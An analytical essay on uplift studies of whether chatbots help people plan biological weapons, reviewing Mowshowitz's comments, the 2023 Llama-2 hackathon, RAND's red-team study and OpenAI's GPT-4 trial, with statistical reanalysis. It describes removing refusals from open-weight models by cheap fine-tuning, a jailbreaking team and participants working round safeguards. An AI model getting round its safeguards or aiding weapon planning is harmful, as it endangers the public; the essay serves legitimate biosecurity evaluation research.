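# Zvi Mowshowitz on Whether AI Helps People Make Biological Weapons

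## The 2023 dispute over open models, and the experiment he proposed

Researchers in AI safety and biosecurity have argued since about 2023 over whether chatbots make it easier to build a biological weapon. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain most published biology and answer follow-up questions about it. Until early 2024, no controlled study had tested whether that adds much to what a determined person can already find with a search engine. RAND, an American research institute, then found no significant effect, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found a small one that it called statistically inconclusive.

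Zvi Mowshowitz commented on both. A former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player, he writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, whose long weekly round-ups of AI news have titles such as "AI #37". His worries about AI extend well beyond biology. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview recorded in February 2024, he said that AI above a certain level would rapidly produce still more capable AI, and that almost all the possible results "would be very, very bad". Three months before he reviewed the two studies, he had described what a good biology experiment would look like and argued that a reassuring result would prove little.

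### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

To measure uplift, researchers compare a group that uses the model with a control group that does the same task without it. If seven teams in ten produce a workable plan with a chatbot, and seven in ten also do so with a search engine, the uplift is zero. Researchers could not know this without the control group. They assign people to the groups at random so that the more skilled or motivated do not end up mostly in one group.

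Keeping AI away from the control group has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Either way, the control group gets some help from AI, which shrinks the measured gap between the groups.

Getting information is also only one part of making a weapon. Someone must acquire materials, do the laboratory work, notice when it has gone wrong, and release the result. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current models can supply some of it, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) says that high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory.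 A study of written plans therefore cannot show how many people could carry one out.

### A hackathon with no control group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, posted *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* in October 2023. The paper is about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can undo this in an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further.

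The team used Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model. The "Base" version kept Meta's safety training. Outside developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything. That fine-tuning cost about $200, while Gopal and colleagues estimated that training such a model from scratch would cost $3–6 million in rented computing. The team then spent about $20 more to train the Spicy version on published virology papers.

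Seventeen people took part, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours questioning both models side by side, searching the web as needed, and trying to work out how to acquire a historical pandemic virus. The organisers told them to make their pretended malice obvious so that a current model could stand in for a future one with excellent safeguards. The organisers reasoned that the future model would refuse any dangerous request, however innocently phrased, while current safeguards catch mainly the blatant ones. Eleven of the seventeen followed the instruction throughout.

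Base almost always refused. Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. The organisers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information each route to the virus required. Nobody assembled a complete plan, though one participant came very close. Participants also lost considerable time to invented citations and facts. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how well the developer had safeguarded the models.

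The design supports part of this. It compares a model that refuses with one that does not, so it shows how much difference refusals make and how cheaply someone can remove them. It yields no estimate of uplift, because nobody attempted the task with the web alone. Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of the team at SecureBio, made a similar complaint in *Public Weights?* (2023). He thought the paper adequately showed that publishing weights lets others strip out safeguards, but found it unclear whether the paper also claimed that current models already help people cause a pandemic. To test that second claim, he wanted a group without an LLM. He added that even this comparison would be imperfect, since a real attacker could take a biology class or pay an expert. He guessed that people without a model would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market he cited put the probability of that at only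 17%.

### 1a3orn's two tests

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a harsher critique in the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023). It focused mainly on a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had argued that some highly capable future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn looked up every citation about biological risk in that paper, added the hackathon as another example, and asked whether any of this evidence passed two tests.

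The principle of substitution requires evidence that LLMs provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia explains it. The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is the main obstacle for would-be attackers. For atomic bombs the main obstacle is refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect tutor would make the task only 0.1% easier.

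The hackathon fails the substitution test because it lacked what 1a3orn called a "just google it" baseline. Gopal and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that LLMs can be dangerous without supplying anything secret, because they make existing knowledge quicker to find and easier to understand. 1a3orn replaced "LLMs" with "Google search" in their defence. It read just as well, and few people would take it as a case for outlawing search engines. 1a3orn also objected to a 1 November revision of the paper, which added that the extra virology training had made no appreciable difference, because the paper reported no experiment that could show this.

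Other parts of the essay are weaker. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of this research, might have got the conclusions it was paying for. Commenters pointed out that the foundation had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle. In any case, a missing control group is a flaw no matter who funds the study. Commenters also noted that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky, and 1a3orn admitted giving too little attention to the difference between current and future models.

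One of the hackathon paper's authors, speaking personally, replied underneath that a search-only control would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it. The author conceded that without this control, the paper could not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. The author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that LLMs are "basically cheap domain experts" that can act as tutors, and asked whether sceptics would also bet that LLMs will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

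This is a good question and shifts the burden of proof somewhat, but it does not answer the blocker test, since a drug company already has the laboratories and staff that an attacker may lack. Pressed on this, the author said that a tutor also helps with practical work, by answering the everyday questions a beginner would otherwise ask a senior graduate student. 1a3orn replied that such questions look innocent, so closed models will answer them too, and restricting open ones would achieve little. Both sides eventually accepted that nobody had shown an uplift from current models, but they still disagreed about what to expect of later ones.

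### The experiment in "AI #37"

Mowshowitz took up the dispute in "AI #37", in November 2023. He called the critique a "highly partisan takedown" that repeated the usual arguments. On substance, he replied briefly that either making things easier to do does not much matter, in which case a model trained on public information is harmless, or it matters a great deal, which was his own view. This is fair but incomplete, because *how much* easier is exactly what an uplift study measures, so his point supports running one. Mowshowitz seems to have seen this. He did not dispute that "such a study has not been run", and he called running one a "highly reasonable thing to do", provided that it would persuade people who were not already persuaded and that they would then change what they supported.

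In his first draft of the experiment, enough groups would take part to give an adequate sample, and each would be randomly assigned to an arm. Every group would have a budget, a period of time and freedom to act in the world. Its goal would be to synthesise a dangerous biological agent or produce a plan for doing so. Groups in the treatment arm would have a fully unrestricted version of Anthropic's model Claude and an Anthropic engineer to help them get the most out of it. Groups in the control arm would have a similar engineer but no Claude. Without an engineer in the control arm, the treatment groups might do better merely because they had an extra skilled person.

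He gave no sample size, though the usefulness of the result depends heavily on it. Suppose one group in ten succeeds without the model and one in five succeeds with it. With twenty groups in each arm, we would expect two successes without the model and four with it. Even if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about four times in ten. The study would very probably end in a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. A difference is significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less often than some chosen threshold, such as 5% of the time. A null result does not prove that no difference exists. How strongly it counts against an effect depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

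Mowshowitz did not want "a robust sample's worth of groups running around trying to make bioweapons", and called that experiment over the line. He proposed having the groups try to make a harmless compound instead, one that is about as hard to make and requires similar expertise. Any public chatbot would also help the control group with a harmless compound, so he suggested barring that group from using LLMs, monitoring its queries, or giving it a version of Claude fine-tuned to refuse help with that one compound.

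These options are not quite interchangeable. Barring the control group from using LLMs measures what a model adds to the internet. Giving it a Claude that refuses only on the crucial point measures what removing refusals adds for people who already have a chatbot, which is the hackathon's comparison with a better outcome measure. Letting groups submit a plan instead of a product also matters more than he acknowledged, because a plan tests only information, and testing the blocker principle requires a product. Still, the draft was a clear advance on anything published at the time, with randomization, a control arm and, in its physical version, a real laboratory result. Later trials came close to it, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone.

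Mowshowitz overstated the argument his experiment would test. He described it as the claim that an unrestricted Claude would already "substantially enhance" a motivated group's ability to make a weapon. Anthropic had claimed less in public. In the statement that *Propaganda or Science* quotes, the company called the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". A null result in 2023 would have counted against Mowshowitz's version but not Anthropic's.

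Mowshowitz wanted "a major commitment" before anyone went to this trouble. He expected that otherwise the person who had asked for the study might shift a little or not at all, and that everyone else would find reasons to dismiss it. Asking for a commitment is reasonable when an experiment is this expensive. But he named nothing that he himself would give up if the treatment arm did no better, and his next paragraph explained why he would not have to give up much.

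### Danger now, safety later

He wrote that "it is much harder to establish future safety this way than future danger". If a study shows that a model is dangerous now, later models will be at least as dangerous. But someone may still find a better way to use a model that a study found safe, and the finding "definitely does not mean that future more capable models will be safe".

Let U(*c*, *e*) be the uplift from a model of capability *c*, given an amount *e* of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training or expert help that people use to get its best performance. A study measures U at a single point. If U never falls as *c* and *e* rise, the experiment gives a lower bound on future uplift but no upper bound, so a low result does not rule out high uplift later. The assumption that U never falls is especially safe for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands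 of people have downloaded, so the best model available to an attacker does not get worse.

This is right so far, but U could never fall and still never rise much. If the real obstacle is equipment, materials or skill at the bench, models could improve for years while U stays nearly flat. A null result would then be a decent guide to the future, at least if it came with evidence about where attackers actually get stuck. One null result is weak evidence about next year's model, but a series of them across steadily stronger models would be much better evidence. The asymmetry correctly shows that a null result doesn't prove safety, but it is not in itself a reason to expect danger.

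How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds that lone actors mainly gain information and are still limited by their expertise and ability to do the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and turn information into working capacity. Mowshowitz's proposed experiment used groups with budgets, so a positive result would not have applied to a lone amateur, however capable the next model was.

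Danger also depends on defences, which no uplift study varies. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile vaccines. With better defences, a model that was dangerous in one year may be less so a few years later, so the step from "danger now" to "at least as much danger later" fails. Mowshowitz half acknowledged this immediately after making the asymmetry argument, when he wrote that a sufficiently capable open model would enable serious misuse "if not defended against by sufficiently capable forces". He should have included that condition in the argument itself.

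Scott Alexander adds a political defence in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would panic governments into a ban. He says the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that the small attack may not come first. Open weights pose a further problem, because a ban can stop the next release, but the model the attacker used would already be on other people's computers.

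## RAND's red-team study and how he read a null result

RAND published its study in January 2024, within three months of "AI #37". Unlike the hackathon, it had random assignment and a control group, both of which Mowshowitz's draft had asked for. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked whether an LLM helps a non-state group plan a biological attack better than the internet alone does. They organised the participants into red teams, which play the part of the attacker.

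### How the study worked

Forty-five researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in teams of three. The suggested make-up for the twelve main teams was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. Three of these teams tackled each of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a model called LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which were both available in summer 2023.

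Teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Each team wrote an operational plan for an attack and did no laboratory work. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans, met for two days to argue over their disagreements, and scored them again.

Each plan got one score for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This penalises lopsided plans. Two 3s give a viability of 3, while a 5 and a 1 give only 2.2. The twelve main teams scored as follows.

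| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A averaged 0.12 points more than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 87% of the time). Teams with LLM B averaged 0.56 points less (p = 0.25). Neither difference is close to significant. No team wrote a workable plan. The best of these twelve teams scored 5.11 on a scale where "satisfactory" begins at 7.

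### Refusals, errors and three extra teams

Judging by the chat logs and interviews, the models seem to have helped so little because LLM A refused many detailed questions and LLM B, though it answered more readily, was slow to give useful detail and sometimes wrong. One LLM A team said that it "defaulted to using Google instead", and LLM B's users spent time checking its answers. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with the model but received the lowest score of the twelve. Users' satisfaction may therefore be a poor guide to performance, and much of the evidence from the hackathon was that participants *found* the unrestricted model more useful.

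After seeing these difficulties, Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at jailbreaking, or wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. This team had no background in biology or military operations, yet it scored 5.24, the highest of all. Its score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts marked its plan and the plan did not go through the formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the logs, the team seemed to have done well on biology by reading the academic literature carefully rather than by relying on the model. It also did not use the model for the main tactics of its plan.

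Two other teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. Both had an LLM and scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen teams. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so we can't tell from these scores whether the LLMs helped. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM.

### What twelve teams can rule out

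The report gives p-values but no confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The report also doesn't name the test it used, but Welch's t-test reproduces its figures from the scores in the table. This test compares two averages without assuming that scores vary equally in both groups.

The four internet-only scores have a variance of 0.34, and the four LLM A scores have a variance of 1.57. The standard error of the difference between the group means is therefore √(0.34/4 + 1.57/4), or about 0.69 points. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.7 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −1.8 to +2.0 points for LLM A. For LLM B, it runs from −1.6 to +0.5 points.

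A two-point gain would be large on this scale. It would lift an average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 5.5, or roughly from "significant flaws" to between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws". The study could not rule out that LLM A raised scores by this much, or that it lowered them by nearly as much.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which fits the results only if we pool the two models. Across both models, the teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams, with an interval from about −1.25 to +0.8, so an average gain of a full point looks unlikely. But an attacker can choose the more helpful model, and the pooled figure averages it with the less helpful one. "Detected" is also generous, because a true average gain of exactly one point would have produced a significant difference only about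 half the time.

In a study this small, one unusual team can change which group scores higher. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Without that scenario, the LLM A teams score 0.25 points below the internet-only teams instead of 0.12 above.

The failure of every plan is in some ways more informative than the difference between groups, because it can be interpreted without comparing them. Eleven of the fifteen teams had a model, and none of those eleven wrote a plan that the experts thought workable. But if each team with a model had a 24% chance of success, all eleven would still fail about one time in twenty.

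### Four sentences in "AI #49"

Mowshowitz covered RAND's study on 1 February 2024, in "AI #49". In the body of the post, he discussed it in three sentences after a longer discussion of OpenAI's study. He wrote that "the skeptical case actually comes from elsewhere", offered "positive reinforcement for publication of negative results", and reported that RAND had found "(against interest) that current LLMs do not outperform Google at planning bioweapon attacks". In the introduction, he described RAND's finding as "showing no improvement". He called OpenAI's small improvement "still harmless now" and said the question was "what will happen in the future as capabilities advance".

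Mowshowitz did not criticise RAND's methods there, so he accepted the study and treated it as better evidence for the sceptics than OpenAI's.

He did not explain "against interest". Presumably he meant that RAND had more to gain from finding a danger. The same researchers had released a report in October 2023 that raised the possibility that LLMs could assist a biological attack, as the news site DailyAI noted. RAND also had significant funding from Open Philanthropy, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which drew on reporting by Politico. If so, the result fits poorly with 1a3orn's suggestion that the foundation was getting the conclusions it paid for. A finding against interest is less likely to be slanted, but it is no more precise, and imprecision is the main problem here.

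His summary was also slightly too favourable to the sceptics. RAND compared teams that had an LLM and the internet with teams that had only the internet, rather than comparing LLMs with Google. And a null result from twelve teams does not show "no improvement". In the same post he objected to OpenAI's reliance on a lack of statistical significance and told it to run a larger study, but he did not ask the same of RAND, whose sample was much smaller. This is partly excusable, because RAND's pooled estimate suggested a slight decline with an LLM, while OpenAI's results suggested an improvement. Still, he was more lenient with the study that went against his view.

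In "AI #49", he also commented on a paper about how to audit AI models, calling fine-tuning "a vital part of any worthwhile test" unless nobody would ever be allowed to fine-tune the model. He did not apply this remark to RAND's study, but RAND tested no fine-tuned models. By his standard, the study's result tells us little about open-weight models, the subject of the 2023 dispute.

### What other critics said

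Others did raise this. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the top-rated comment under Lizka's *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024) pointed out that both models had safeguards, which a user of an open model could probably remove. Another commenter replied that the jailbreaking team's success did not seem to come from the model. This reply is reasonable but weak, because it rests on a single team and because a model persuaded to answer is not the same as one with its refusals trained away. Better evidence soon came from trials that Anthropic reported for its Claude 3 models, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33*. People with access to models lacking safeguards were slightly more accurate and efficient, but the effect was too small to trigger the company's internal review. Safeguards therefore probably hid some of the models'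 effect in RAND's study, but perhaps not much.

Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, focused on how far the result generalises. He noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with more teams, and that nobody could relate the result to a particular model's abilities because RAND did not name the models. He also wanted a systematic comparison of *why* the plans failed, since two plans with the same low score may have quite different faults. He credited RAND for using four open-ended scenarios, which make its result more general than one from a single scenario. But they also made the teams' plans differ for many reasons unrelated to the models.

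Walsh's main complaint was that RAND claimed more than it had tested. The teams only wrote plans, yet RAND said in its publicity that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), an item in RAND's newsletter, even said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". A null result from twelve teams could not establish that. A study of plans could also miss any help that a model gives in the laboratory.

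The report is more careful in places. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They acknowledged testing no models without guardrails, and said their participants or their design might have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. They also said they had not measured how far current models were from being useful, so the next generation might or might not be useful. These caveats are in tension with their headline finding that attack planning "lies beyond the existing capability frontier of LLMs".

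### Is his position consistent?

It is consistent to accept RAND's result and still worry about later models. RAND did both, as did the Center for AI Safety, which concluded that chatbots were "not clearly a biosecurity threat" but that future systems might be. Sceptics can also agree about current models. In a critical review, Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors found the research on AI and biological risk immature, and they too saw no immediate risk in current models.

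Mowshowitz and 1a3orn disagree about why there was no effect. If 1a3orn was right that information is not the main obstacle, better models will not help much either. Mowshowitz's forecast assumes that information matters but the 2023 models were not good enough at supplying it. Both explanations predict a null result in 2023, so the result is not evidence for one over the other. It is mainly evidence against a third view, that chatbots were already a great help.

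The chat logs are more useful here than the scores. Refusals, errors and slow answers are faults that better models or fine-tuning could remove, which fits his explanation. But the highest-scoring team apparently got what it needed from published papers, so missing information may not have been what held the others back. I give the refusals and errors somewhat more weight because they affected most of the teams with a model, while the high score came from only one team. Both observations concern only planning. On the stages after planning, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a later RAND paper, challenged the importance of tacit knowledge.

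His view is hard to refute because he attached no date or level of capability to it. Given the asymmetry he had set out in "AI #37", he could answer every null result by saying that the question is what happens next. He wrote in "AI #49" that OpenAI's study had moved him towards thinking GPT-4 was more helpful than he had expected, but he reported no opposite change after RAND's study. If a positive result raises an estimate, a null result from a study with any statistical power should lower it at least slightly.

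One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested testing the forecast by repeating RAND's study with an older model, GPT-3, and with each new generation, to see whether 2023 was merely when models stopped hindering people and became neutral. If scores stayed flat even for unrestricted models that rarely made mistakes, Mowshowitz would have to explain what difference he expected future capability to make.

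## OpenAI's GPT-4 study and his criticism of its statistics

Mowshowitz wrote more about OpenAI's study, which came out on 31 January 2024, the day before his newsletter. It was the larger of the two, with 100 people who worked alone instead of in teams. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presents the trial as a first attempt at a "tripwire", a test that would warn the company when a model starts to make dangerous biological information easier to get.

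### How the study worked

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25. Mowshowitz wondered whether people could still use another company's model, such as Claude. OpenAI did not allow this in the internet-only arms, and told them that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the tools built into search engines.

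Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had lent RAND some of its researchers, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant attempted all five tasks in random order during a session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent, so no participant's answers could be combined into a plan for one weapon.

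An expert from Gryphon graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert and an automated grader checked the scores. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained every key step, and completeness measured whether it contained the practical details those steps need. OpenAI also recorded how innovative each answer was, how long it took and how difficult the participant found the task.

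OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions without refusing, but for security reasons gave the students the ordinary version.

### A small gain and a footnote

With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the experts gained 0.82 points and the students 0.41. OpenAI saw no clear effect on the other three measures. It also counted the people who scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for concern, and found more of them among those using GPT-4 on almost every task.

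None of these differences was statistically significant. For the average scores, OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when researchers run many at once. It concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. But it added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI doesn't specify which group it means, but presumably it is the experts, whose difference was three and a half times the students'.

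### His objections

Mowshowitz thought the study was "a useful first thing to do", but he called its conclusion "a Bad Use of Statistical Significance Testing". He saw "improvement here across the board" among the experts, which he considered "quite obviously not a coincidence". He argued that citing the small sample "does not get you out of the fact that the improvement is there". If a study lacks power and its result would matter in a larger one, he wrote, "the play is to redo the study with increased power".

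He described the participants as "users who lack expertise in using GPT-4". He thought they "(mostly?)" did not know how to write good prompts or build customised versions of ChatGPT, and "presumably did not do any fine tuning". For a second test, he suggested "increasing sample size to 100" and pairing each student and expert with an OpenAI employee, much as he had earlier wanted to pair teams with an Anthropic engineer. He now thought GPT-4 "more helpful in these types of tasks than I expected", and joked that such results were good advertising because they suggested GPT-4 was useful for many other tasks too.

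These are a few short paragraphs with no calculations in them. The calculations support him on power, but less so on coincidence.

### What the correction cost

*Etymologia* (2015), a note on the origin of the term "Bonferroni correction", explains that the correction divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI ran separate tests for each measure, task and group of participants, but did not state the total. For example, five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold for each test from 5% to 0.1%.

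The smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

*d* = (*z* + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary among people in the same arm, and *n* is the number of people per arm. OpenAI used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. For that kind of test, *z* is 1.64 at a 5% threshold and 3.09 at 0.1%. With 25 people per arm and no correction, *d* is about 2.49 × 0.283, or 0.70.

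| People per arm | Threshold for each test | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.1% (50 tests) | 1.11 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.1% (50 tests) | 0.56 |

Psychologists usually consider 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. If GPT-4 really raised scores by half a standard deviation, an uncorrected test with 25 people per arm would miss the effect about 45% of the time. The same test corrected for 50 comparisons would miss it about 91% of the time, which would make it a poor tripwire.

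OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in tests of dangerous models a false negative may be much worse. It planned to use the data to choose the sample size for the next round. Mowshowitz told OpenAI to redo the study with more power, which it already intended to do, so his real disagreement is with the headline.

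The headline should not say "at most", because a null result does not set an upper limit on the true effect. If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points must be at least 1.68 standard errors, so the standard error is no more than about 0.52 points. The widest 95% confidence interval consistent with this runs from about −0.2 to +1.9 points. The true gain could therefore be twice the observed one, and it is not clear that OpenAI would call that mild.

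Some readers stated the result more strongly than OpenAI had. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though its text said only that the effect was not strong. A note about the statistical dispute was later added to the post. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the critical review that Hooker co-wrote, listed the result as "No statistically significant uplift". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* is closer to OpenAI's report, describing "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

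People have continued to draw reassurance from small samples since GPT-4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants and a significant outlier, and still concludes that neither of the two models tested offers novices material uplift.

### The case for correcting

OpenAI did have a reason to correct for multiple comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" results on average. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* puts the chance of at least one false positive at 40% for ten independent tests, and the same formula gives 92% for fifty. Without a correction, a researcher who reported only the best of fifty results could nearly always claim an uplift.

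Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, published a critique similar to Mowshowitz's, but it addresses the footnote directly. He argued that the correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate. He thought it should have run one simple test of that hypothesis and reported a significant result.

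The statistical guidance mostly supports him. *When to use the Bonferroni correction* advises against using it routinely, and suggests considering it when researchers want a single test of whether anything differs at all, when they must avoid a false positive, or when they run many tests without having planned their hypotheses. A tripwire is nearly the opposite of a case where false positives must be avoided. The tests also overlap, because the same people did all five tasks and a good answer tends to be both accurate and complete, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

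But Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when researchers run a single analysis of a hypothesis they held beforehand, because they might have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. If completeness had risen clearly and accuracy had not, OpenAI could just as easily have written a footnote about total completeness. This weakens the footnote somewhat but doesn't invalidate it, since accuracy is the first outcome OpenAI lists and the natural one to choose.

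OpenAI could have kept most of the study's statistical power by naming one main test for each group before the trial began. Two tests at 2.5% each would have raised the smallest detectable effect only from 0.70 to 0.79 standard deviations. *Reduce or not reduce* (2026), a guide to choosing sample sizes in animal research, advises researchers to limit the number of planned comparisons in advance, because correcting for many comparisons makes effects much harder to detect. Marcus asked for something close to this: a larger group of experts and "a single preregistered test". That is a better request than Mowshowitz's, because a bigger study with fifty corrected tests could lead to the same argument.

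### Was it a coincidence?

Mowshowitz relied on the experts' improvement across the board. More experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin tosses all landing on a chosen side, a 1 in 32 chance. "Even by that crude measure," he wrote, "the result is significant."

The measure is too crude because it treats the five tasks as independent, like coin tosses, although the same 25 people with GPT-4 did all of them. If that group happened to include a few unusually able biologists, it would do better on every task even without the model. If the five differences correlated at 0.5, for example, chance alone would make all five favour GPT-4 one time in six, so that result would hardly be remarkable.

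Marcus also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he called it shocking that OpenAI had not remarked on this. But if five successes were distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He had also picked this task out of ten comparisons, five for experts and five for students, which is the kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage.

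The footnote is better evidence than either argument. Read as before, it implies that the experts' gain was at least 1.68 standard errors. Such a result is at least four times as probable if the true gain is 0.88 points as it is if the true gain is zero. This comparison favors GPT-4 because it uses the true gain that best fits the data. Mowshowitz was still right to raise his estimate of how much GPT-4 helps, but he was wrong to call the matter obvious.

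### Experts, refusals and skill with the model

He also suggested that the experts gained more because they "presumably knew what questions to ask". This has a little support, as OpenAI read a sample of the conversations and found that the experts had asked more detailed questions. But only the experts had the research-only model, which did not refuse. Some students spent a fair amount of time trying to get round the ordinary model's safeguards, and about 10% of student conversations contained a refusal, against 1% of expert conversations. The research-only model also differed in other ways, such as giving longer lists and citing sources more freely. The study therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from the model.

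The gap of 0.63 points between the two gains in accuracy may not be real. If each gain has a standard error of about half a point, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could easily produce a gap that size.

OpenAI later used a design that can separate the two explanations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a version trained not to refuse. Comparing the two GPT-4o versions within each group shows the effect of refusals, and comparing experts with novices on the same version shows the effect of expertise. The card charts the pass rates, but its text gives no sample size or significance test.

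Mowshowitz's description of the participants as lacking expertise with GPT-4 is only partly right. OpenAI trained all of them to use language models, covering prompting techniques, common ways around refusals and typical errors, and gave them time to practise and ask staff questions. But this training was not equivalent to months of experience, and very few of the experts used such models daily. OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience on accuracy, though it had too few participants to be sure.

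Mowshowitz presumably guessed correctly that no participant did any fine-tuning. But the experts already had a model that did not refuse, which is a large part of what a malicious user would want from fine-tuning. They did not have a model with extra training in biology.

Other features of the trial support him more strongly than the ones he named. GPT-4 ran without web browsing or data analysis, which OpenAI thought could have made it noticeably more useful. Participants worked for hours, while an attacker could take months. Using the model was optional, so some people in the GPT-4 arms never opened it, which dilutes the measured effect. These limits suggest that the trial understated how much GPT-4 could help a determined user.

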